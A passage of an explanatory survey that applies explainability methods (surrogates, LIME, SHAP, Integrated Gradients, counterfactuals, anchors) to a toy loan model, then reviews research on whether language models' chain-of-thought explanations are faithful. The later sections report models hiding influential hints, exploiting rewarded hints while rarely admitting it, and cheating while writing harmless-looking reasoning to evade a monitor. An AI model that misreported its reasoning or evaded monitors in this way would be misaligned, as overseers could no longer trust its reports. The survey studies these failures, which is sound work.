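The slopes are correct averages. People with high incomes score 0.15 more on average than people with low incomes, but the slope doesn't show that high income adds 0.3 for those with low debt and nothing for the rest. The surrogate's score is off by 0.075 for every combination. Its decisions match the model's in seven cases out of eight, so its fidelity is 0.875.

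The exception is someone with a high income, low debt and an unfavoured postcode. The lender approves this person at 0.5, but the surrogate's score is 0.425. The refused applicant would be in this position after paying off the debt, so anyone relying on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that paying it off would not be enough.

A decision tree can reproduce all eight decisions. It approves everyone in a favoured postcode, and other people only if their income is high and their debt is low. The linear surrogate was fitted to every possible input, so its mistake comes from its linear form and more data would not correct it.

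An analyst cannot list every input to a real model, and few records satisfy all the conditions along a long branch, so a growing tree soon runs out of data. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), Trepan generates extra inputs when too few training examples are available for a test. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, base their method on generating inputs. They estimate the distribution of the training data, sample new inputs that satisfy the conditions on a branch, query the black box for its outputs, and add the test that best separates those outputs. On every dataset they tried, their trees matched the black box more closely than trees from a standard algorithm. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, their tree had a fidelity score of 0.90 and the standard tree 0.82, where 1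 is perfect.

The result still depends partly on chance. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 20,000 samples per test, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes matched between any two trees, compared with 25% for an older method. They prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges on the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited data, but that tree may not match the black box. The proof also assumes that no two tests are ever equally good. The loan model violates this assumption because income and debt are equally good tests after the postcode, so the procedure can produce two trees that look different but make identical decisions.

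An analyst with access to the internals of a tree ensemble can avoid approximation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Vidal and Schiffer's method for compiling any such ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. The smallest exact tree for the lender's thousand trees might still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

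### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) requires its surrogate to be right only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. It fits a linear model to the black box's scores for many altered copies of one application, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

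$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a simplified version of it that records which features keep their original values. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $d$ from the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast. The penalty $\Omega$ rules out any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Finding the best surrogate exactly is too slow, so LIME first selects $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

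For the refused applicant, the narrowest useful neighbourhood contains the application and three copies that each change one feature. The scores are 0.2 for the original, 0.2 with a low income, 0.5 with low debt and 0.6 with a favoured postcode. A linear model fits these four points exactly, with slopes of 0 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.4 for postcode. LIME's coding would reverse the signs for debt and postcode, because it measures the effect of keeping the applicant's current value. With $K=1$, the explanation would mention only the postcode.

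The slopes depend on $\sigma$. If the analyst fits all eight combinations and each changed feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the slopes are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.4. If all copies have equal weight, the slopes are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4, the same as for the global surrogate. The slope for income can be anywhere from 0 to 0.15, depending on how large an area the analyst counts as local.

The narrow surrogate also matches seven of the model's eight decisions, but it gets a different person wrong. It would approve someone with a low income, low debt and an unfavoured postcode, whom the lender refuses. The two surrogates have equal fidelity over the whole table, but only the narrow one correctly predicts what would happen if the refused applicant paid off the debt.

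LIME is fast enough for routine use. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with a thousand trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. They also used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

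LIME assumes that the black box is roughly linear near the input and that the features it alters can represent what the model responds to. For images, LIME greys out patches, so it cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) add in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not keep separate copies for testing. A good fit may therefore only mean that the surrogate fits the copies it was trained on.

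### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where the Shapley value shares a group's earnings among its members. The features are the members, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known. If $N$ is the set of all $m$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

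$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average change over all possible orders.

For the refused applicant, the expected scores are as follows.

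| Known features | None | $I$ | $D$ | $P$ | $I,D$ | $I,P$ | $D,P$ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Learning about the high debt first lowers the expected score from 0.475 to 0.4. Learning about it after the income lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.4, because high income had raised hopes of the bonus for having both. After the postcode, the drop is from 0.275 to 0.2, and after both other features it is from 0.35 to 0.2. The weights on these four changes are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives

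$$\phi_D=\tfrac13(-0.075)+\tfrac16(-0.15)+\tfrac16(-0.075)+\tfrac13(-0.15)=-0.1125$$

The same calculation gives +0.0375 for income and −0.2 for postcode. The three values add up to −0.275, the difference between the applicant's 0.2 and the average of 0.475.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this division has three properties at once. The shares add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature gets nothing (missingness), and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency). The result justifies the division for a given $v$ but not the choice of $v$, and most models cannot accept an application with blanks in it.

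There are two common ways to fill the blanks. The marginal value function, also called interventional, keeps the known values and draws the others from the population regardless of what is known. The conditional one draws them only from people who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

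where $\bar S$ stands for the unknown features. The two agree for the loan model because its features are independent of one another. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but offer independence as a simplifying assumption, which leads to the marginal one.

The choice between the marginal and conditional versions matters when features are related. Suppose the form also asks about a parking permit, which everyone in a favoured postcode has and nobody else does, but the score does not use the answer. The marginal version gives the permit 0 and the postcode −0.2. In the conditional version, the lack of a permit reveals that the applicant lives outside a favoured postcode, so the permit and the postcode each get −0.1. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that, in general, a feature the model does not use always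 gets zero under the marginal version but may not under the conditional one. An engineer who wants to know what the formula uses therefore needs the marginal result, while the conditional result is for someone studying which facts carry information about the score.

A drawback of the marginal version is that it queries the model about people who cannot exist, such as permit holders outside the favoured postcodes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a disagreement over which version to use. Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for nearly all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can distort the shares.

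Exact computation soon becomes impractical because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at twenty. KernelSHAP therefore samples sets and fits a linear model, much as LIME does, but weights a set of size $|S|$ by

$$\pi(S)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that fitting with these weights and no complexity penalty gives the exact Shapley values if the fit covers every set. LIME's usual weights do not give these values. For tree ensembles such as the lender's, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the values exactly in reasonable time.

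A SHAP value doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. The applicant's debt has a value of −0.1125, but paying it off would raise the score by 0.3. The value for debt would rise by only 0.225, to +0.1125. The other 0.075 would appear in the value for income, which would rise from 0.0375 to 0.1125 although income had not changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, trace this problem to interactions between features. In an additive model, where each feature contributes separately, changes in SHAP values do match changes in the prediction. Postcode contributes separately in the loan model, so the difference between its two possible values, −0.2 and +0.2, equals the 0.4 that a favoured postcode adds to the score.

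### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes with each input. Computing it requires a model whose output varies smoothly, such as a neural network, and usually access to the model's internals. A tree ensemble's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't help explain the output.

The loan formula has a useful gradient if $I$, $D$ and $P$ can take values between 0 and 1. Its rates of change are $0.3D$ for income, $0.3I$ for debt and 0.4 for postcode. At the applicant's position they are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as the slopes of the narrow local surrogate. Han and colleagues explain this kind of agreement by showing that LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and four other methods all fit a linear model to the black box around an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use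 and in whether they match the black box's outputs or its slopes.

A plain gradient can miss a feature that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason that the output is 1. Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $b$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradients on the way:

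$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions even if their internal structures differ. Some other methods, including DeepLIFT, do not guarantee this second property.

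The user has to choose the baseline, and for the refused applicant it changes everything.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature at 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every feature at its average, 0.5 | 0.475 | +0.0375 | −0.1125 | −0.2 |
| Every feature at 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The applicant's score is no higher than that of the least favourable application, so that baseline leaves no difference to explain. Compared with the most favourable application, the applicant loses 0.3 through debt and 0.4 through postcode. The average baseline gives exactly the SHAP values, because the score is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed.

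Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, because it determines the minimum, while the Shapley rule splits the credit evenly. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

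For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline because the network's score for it is close to zero. But a black pixel in the actual image equals its baseline value, so the method assigns it no importance, even if the network relies on it. A credit application has no equally obvious baseline.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats finding a counterfactual as a search for a new input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the original $x$ but has a chosen output $y'$:

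$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The squared term penalises missing the target, and the distance $d$ penalises changing the application. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, measures how much that feature usually varies. A change of €1,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change few features, which are easier to communicate.

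For the refused applicant, low debt alone would raise the score to 0.5, and a favoured postcode alone would raise it to 0.6. A low income would leave it at 0.2. Either of the first two changes would be enough for approval, and they are equally large changes to the inputs. The explanation could therefore be "with low debt you would have been approved" or "with a favoured postcode you would have been approved".

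The choice of target can rule out one of the two changes. If the analyst sets the target at exactly 0.5, the squared term penalises the postcode change for overshooting, and only the debt change remains as $\lambda$ grows. If the analyst asks only for a score of at least 0.5, both changes qualify. The distance can also fail on yes-or-no features. If 80% of applicants lived outside the favoured postcodes, the median absolute deviation of the postcode would be zero, and the formula would divide by it.

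The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to use this method, but everything else must stay the same, which may not be true by the time the applicant has acted. If the applicant pays off the debt but moves to a lower-paid job, the score stays at 0.2 and the lender refuses again. A move to a favoured postcode, however, would win approval whatever happened to income and debt. Günther and colleagues propose that providers state the conditions on which their advice depends. In their example, a bank advises a 32-year-old to increase her account balance by $10,000, and she assumes that the advice will still hold after two years of saving.

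The nearest input might also be impossible. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* points out that the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, which are tiny, barely visible changes that make an image classifier give a different label. The altered images lie slightly outside the range of real pictures, so they reveal little about what would change the result for a real one. A method therefore has to check that the suggested input could exist, as well as that it is close to the original.

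A counterfactual also doesn't reveal everything that affected the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* includes a test on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on it. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race was irrelevant. Likewise, the sentence about low debt is true, but the applicant can't tell from it that the lender uses postcodes.

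In practice, the search often stops at an input that changes the decision but isn't the closest one that does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call this a weak counterfactual in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* For the loan applicant, advice to both reduce the debt and move house would be a weak counterfactual, since either step would be enough.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough to hold a decision in place. It consists of conditions that the applicant meets, such as "high debt", and other people who meet them should nearly always get the same decision. Two quantities measure the quality of a rule $R$. Writing $c(z)$ for the decision on input $z$,

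$$\text{precision}(R)=\Pr\bigl[c(z)=c(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }R\bigr],\qquad \text{coverage}(R)=\Pr\bigl[z\text{ satisfies }R\bigr]$$

The rule "unfavoured postcode" applies to half of all applicants, so its coverage is 0.5, and the lender refuses three-quarters of those, so its precision is 0.75. Adding "high debt" raises the precision to 1 but cuts the coverage to 0.25. The anchor includes both conditions if the analyst requires a precision of 0.95, but needs only the postcode condition if 0.7 is enough.

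For a real model, the analyst has to estimate precision from samples. *MAnchors* (2025) therefore defines the explanation as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold with high probability. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text instead minimises the length of the rule, because shorter rules tend to cover more cases. The early version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) also selected the shortest precise rule, partly because short rules are easier to understand.

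Both measures depend on the distribution of the samples. If nearly everyone outside the favoured postcodes had high debt, "unfavoured postcode" alone could pass the 0.95 threshold, even with the same model. An anchor also does not show how to get a different result. "High debt and unfavoured postcode" is equally correct for an applicant with a high income and one with a low income, but paying off the debt would win approval only for the applicant with the high income.

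### One refusal, several correct answers

The methods give the refused applicant different results without any of them having made a mistake.

| Method | Question it answers | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global linear surrogate | How much does the feature add on average, across all applicants? | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Narrow local surrogate, or gradient | How strongly does this applicant's score respond to the feature alone? | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
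| SHAP | How much of the gap between 0.2 and the average of 0.475 belongs to the feature? | +0.0375 | −0.1125 | −0.2 |
| Counterfactual | Would changing only this feature win approval? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anchor with a precision of 1 | Is the feature part of what guarantees refusal? | No | Yes | Yes |

The differences are clearest for income. High earners score more on average, so 0.15 is correct. This applicant would have the same score with a low income, so 0 is also correct. The SHAP value of +0.0375 is positive because someone who knew only that the applicant had a high income would expect an above-average score. It is a mistake to use the answer to one question for another, for example by reading +0.0375 as the amount the applicant would lose by earning less.

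Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a simpler function, $x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives it all to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). They therefore recommend reporting the baseline, the value function and the other choices behind any published attributions. The lender's applicant would need a plainer version, such as "compared with the average applicant".

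### Four other kinds of explanation

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The analyst sets the feature to a chosen value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. For the loan model, the average score is 0.4 when everyone has a low income and 0.55 when everyone has a high one. The averages for debt are the same, and those for postcode are 0.275 and 0.675. The differences equal the slopes of the global surrogate and, like them, do not show the interaction. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show it, since half the lines for income would be flat. Like marginal SHAP, the method combines feature values freely, so its averages can include applicants who could not exist.

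To find prototypes, the analyst supplies a set of records and a measure of similarity, and the method selects a few records that represent the rest or closely resemble the case in question. A lender might show the applicant the files of similar people it refused, with names removed. A poor similarity measure produces a poor explanation. For example, a measure that only counts differing features would rate two people as equally similar to the applicant if one differed only in income and the other only in debt, even if the lender refused the first and approved the second.

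Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. They estimate how the output for $x$ would change if training had given slightly more weight to one record $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,x)=-\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\ell(z)$ is its error on the record. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, which describes how sharply that error rises when the parameters move. The formula avoids retraining the model for every record. It assumes that the error varies smoothly and that training has reached a minimum, which is at best approximately true of large neural networks. The method needs training records as well as the loan formula. If the lender had learned the weight of 0.4 from past loans, influence functions could identify the defaults that made the postcode count for so much.

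TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) starts with examples of a concept the user chooses, such as loan applications from financially stable households, and a set of random applications for comparison. It records the activity in one of the network's layers for both groups and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction from the random group towards the concept group represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of cases in a class, such as approved loans, for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class.

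The method assumes that the concept corresponds to a single direction in that layer and that the user's examples represent it well. Suppose a network computed the loan score with one internal unit for $ID$ and another for $P$, and the user had a separate concept that exactly matched each unit. TCAV counts how often the output rises, not by how much, so both concepts would have a TCAV score of 1 even though one unit adds 0.3 and the other 0.4.

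## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A lender could also give the refused applicant's file to a language model and ask whether to approve the loan. The model can explain its own answer, so the lender gets an explanation without running LIME or SHAP. The explanation will be fluent, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions about it. It may still be false, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

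### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates each token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. In a chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning before it answers, either because the prompt asks it to think step by step or because its developers trained it to. Developers call models with this training reasoning models. The other kind of self-explanation is a rationale that the user requests after the answer. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $c$ the chain of thought and $r$ the rationale, the order is

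$$\text{chain of thought: } c\sim p(\cdot\mid x),\ \ y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,c)\qquad\quad \text{rationale: } y\sim p(\cdot\mid x),\ \ r\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y)$$

where the model draws each text from its probabilities given whatever stands after the bar. The chain of thought can change the answer because it is part of the input from which the model calculates the answer. The rationale cannot, because the answer already exists.

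*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model can write that the third side is 13 cm, then use that number to get the perimeter, 30 cm. But models sometimes write a wrong length, such as 16 cm, and still add 13. They then give the right answer, even though the written steps lead to 33 cm.

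A model's rationale for its answer can differ just as much from the calculation that produced it. Barez and colleagues recount a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others did more exact addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a correct method but leaves out the lookup.

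Training does little to make a model's written reasoning match how it reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers judge a chain of thought by its answer, which a model can reach without following the written steps. Models can also argue for an answer that somebody else supplies. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produced samples of after-the-fact reasoning by giving models the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that led to it.

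A requested rationale is clearly a post-hoc explanation, but it may involve no analysis at all, whereas LIME has to query the model on altered inputs. A chain of thought fits neither of the usual categories. It isn't post-hoc, because it is part of the process that produces the answer rather than a separate step like a surrogate. It doesn't make the model interpretable either, because readers can see the text but can't follow the computation that produced it or turned it into an answer.

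In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "post-hoc" more narrowly, for reasoning that a model produces when its conclusion is already settled. Such reasoning can still appear before the answer, so researchers have to test whether a given chain of thought is post-hoc. Lanham and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning could happen to be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer could be unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), by contrast, includes unfaithfulness in its definition of post-hoc reasoning.

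### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

The most common test of faithfulness adds something to the prompt that may sway the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, the researcher looks for the hint in its reasoning. In the lender's case, the hint might be a note in the file saying that the branch manager wants to refuse the loan.

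Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

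Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

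Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

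These rates depend heavily on the procedure. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, a language model judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that began with a keyword search found it in 97.3%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

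Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender who passed on only the model's final answer could leave out the manager's note even if the reasoning had mentioned it.

Where the hint appears also affects whether the reasoning discloses it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave fifteen open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All fifteen models recorded this less often when the information came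 through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A lending system that retrieves documents about an applicant is closer to the tool condition.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another group of tests checks whether the answer depends on the written steps. Using eight sets of multiple-choice questions, Lanham and colleagues cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer then. On algebra word problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning was post-hoc in their sense.

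They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue. One problem asked for 24% of 30%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. In this case the model clearly used the written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computation. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

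Researchers can delete or edit a step in a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, but neither outcome is conclusive. Barez and colleagues explain that models often have several internal routes to a result, so the answer may stay the same because another route took over when the step was deleted. If the answer changes, the cause may be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written.

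In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what could be inferred about a model's answer from its written reasoning and from its internal activity at the same point. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the internal activity. A second language model read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B well before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

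Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the two improved, so zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

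### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose the lender's model refuses the loan and its explanation is that the applicant has high debt. A reader would then expect the model to approve a similar applicant with low debt, and the lender can test this by running such an application.

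Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would leave. A fixed group of five language models then predicted each model's answer to a question that differed in one or two features, once without its explanation and once with it. Some of the five were also among the 18, so they sometimes predicted their own answers, which a model might do using information that it had left out of the explanation. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

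$$\text{normalised simulatability gain}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For instance, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% gives a score of 0.3, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Scores averaged 0.43 on diabetes and 0.06 on moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that includes human predictors, and Mayne and colleagues call its results positive.

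Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The test is closer to measuring fidelity than faithfulness, because it compares an explanation with outputs. Mayne and colleagues tried to get closer to the computation by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that they contain some information specific to the models that produced them. However, the substitutes still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit did not require access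 to the original computation.

### Whether written reasoning counts as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless somebody verifies it. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, though it need not mention every internal operation. They doubt that chains of thought can reliably meet this standard, because a network does many things in parallel but the text presents a single sequence. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 research papers that used chains of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

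*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that a chain of thought is only text that plays at most a partial role in the model's computation, not the model's own reasoning. That is too strong as a general claim, because cutting the reasoning short often changed the answers to algebra problems.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text has to leave things out. To test this, they sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. For hints in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference in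 these models. The result suggests that some omissions come from selecting what to include, but an applicant normally receives only one explanation.

Their stronger evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

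$$\text{direct effect}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning it produced. With the professor hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all the small models they tested, even though it did not mention the hint. But reasoning can influence an answer without revealing why the model wrote it. If the manager's note led the lender's model to write a long argument about debt, and that argument led to the refusal, the applicant would still not know about the note.

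Zaman and Srivastava also admit that their automated judge was poor at detecting mentions of a hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

The case for written reasoning is strongest on tasks that a model cannot do without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and Boppana and colleagues' results on hard questions support this. Barez and colleagues accept that this makes chains of thought useful for monitoring. A monitor can catch a model cheating on a task if the plan is so complicated that the model has to write it down. But this advantage is fragile, because models trained against such a monitor have learned to cheat while writing reasoning that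 looks harmless.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what the text is for. A developer who monitors thousands of tasks benefits if some of the reasoning reveals a problem, but the refused applicant needs the explanation of one decision to be right. A model may also be able to decide from a few facts about income and debt without written reasoning, and the case for relying on that reasoning is weakest when the model doesn't need it.

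Some defenders reply that people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues answer that others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. They conclude that it is reasonable to hold models to a higher standard.

### How readers respond

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw a different kind of explanation.

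| What readers saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Later explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
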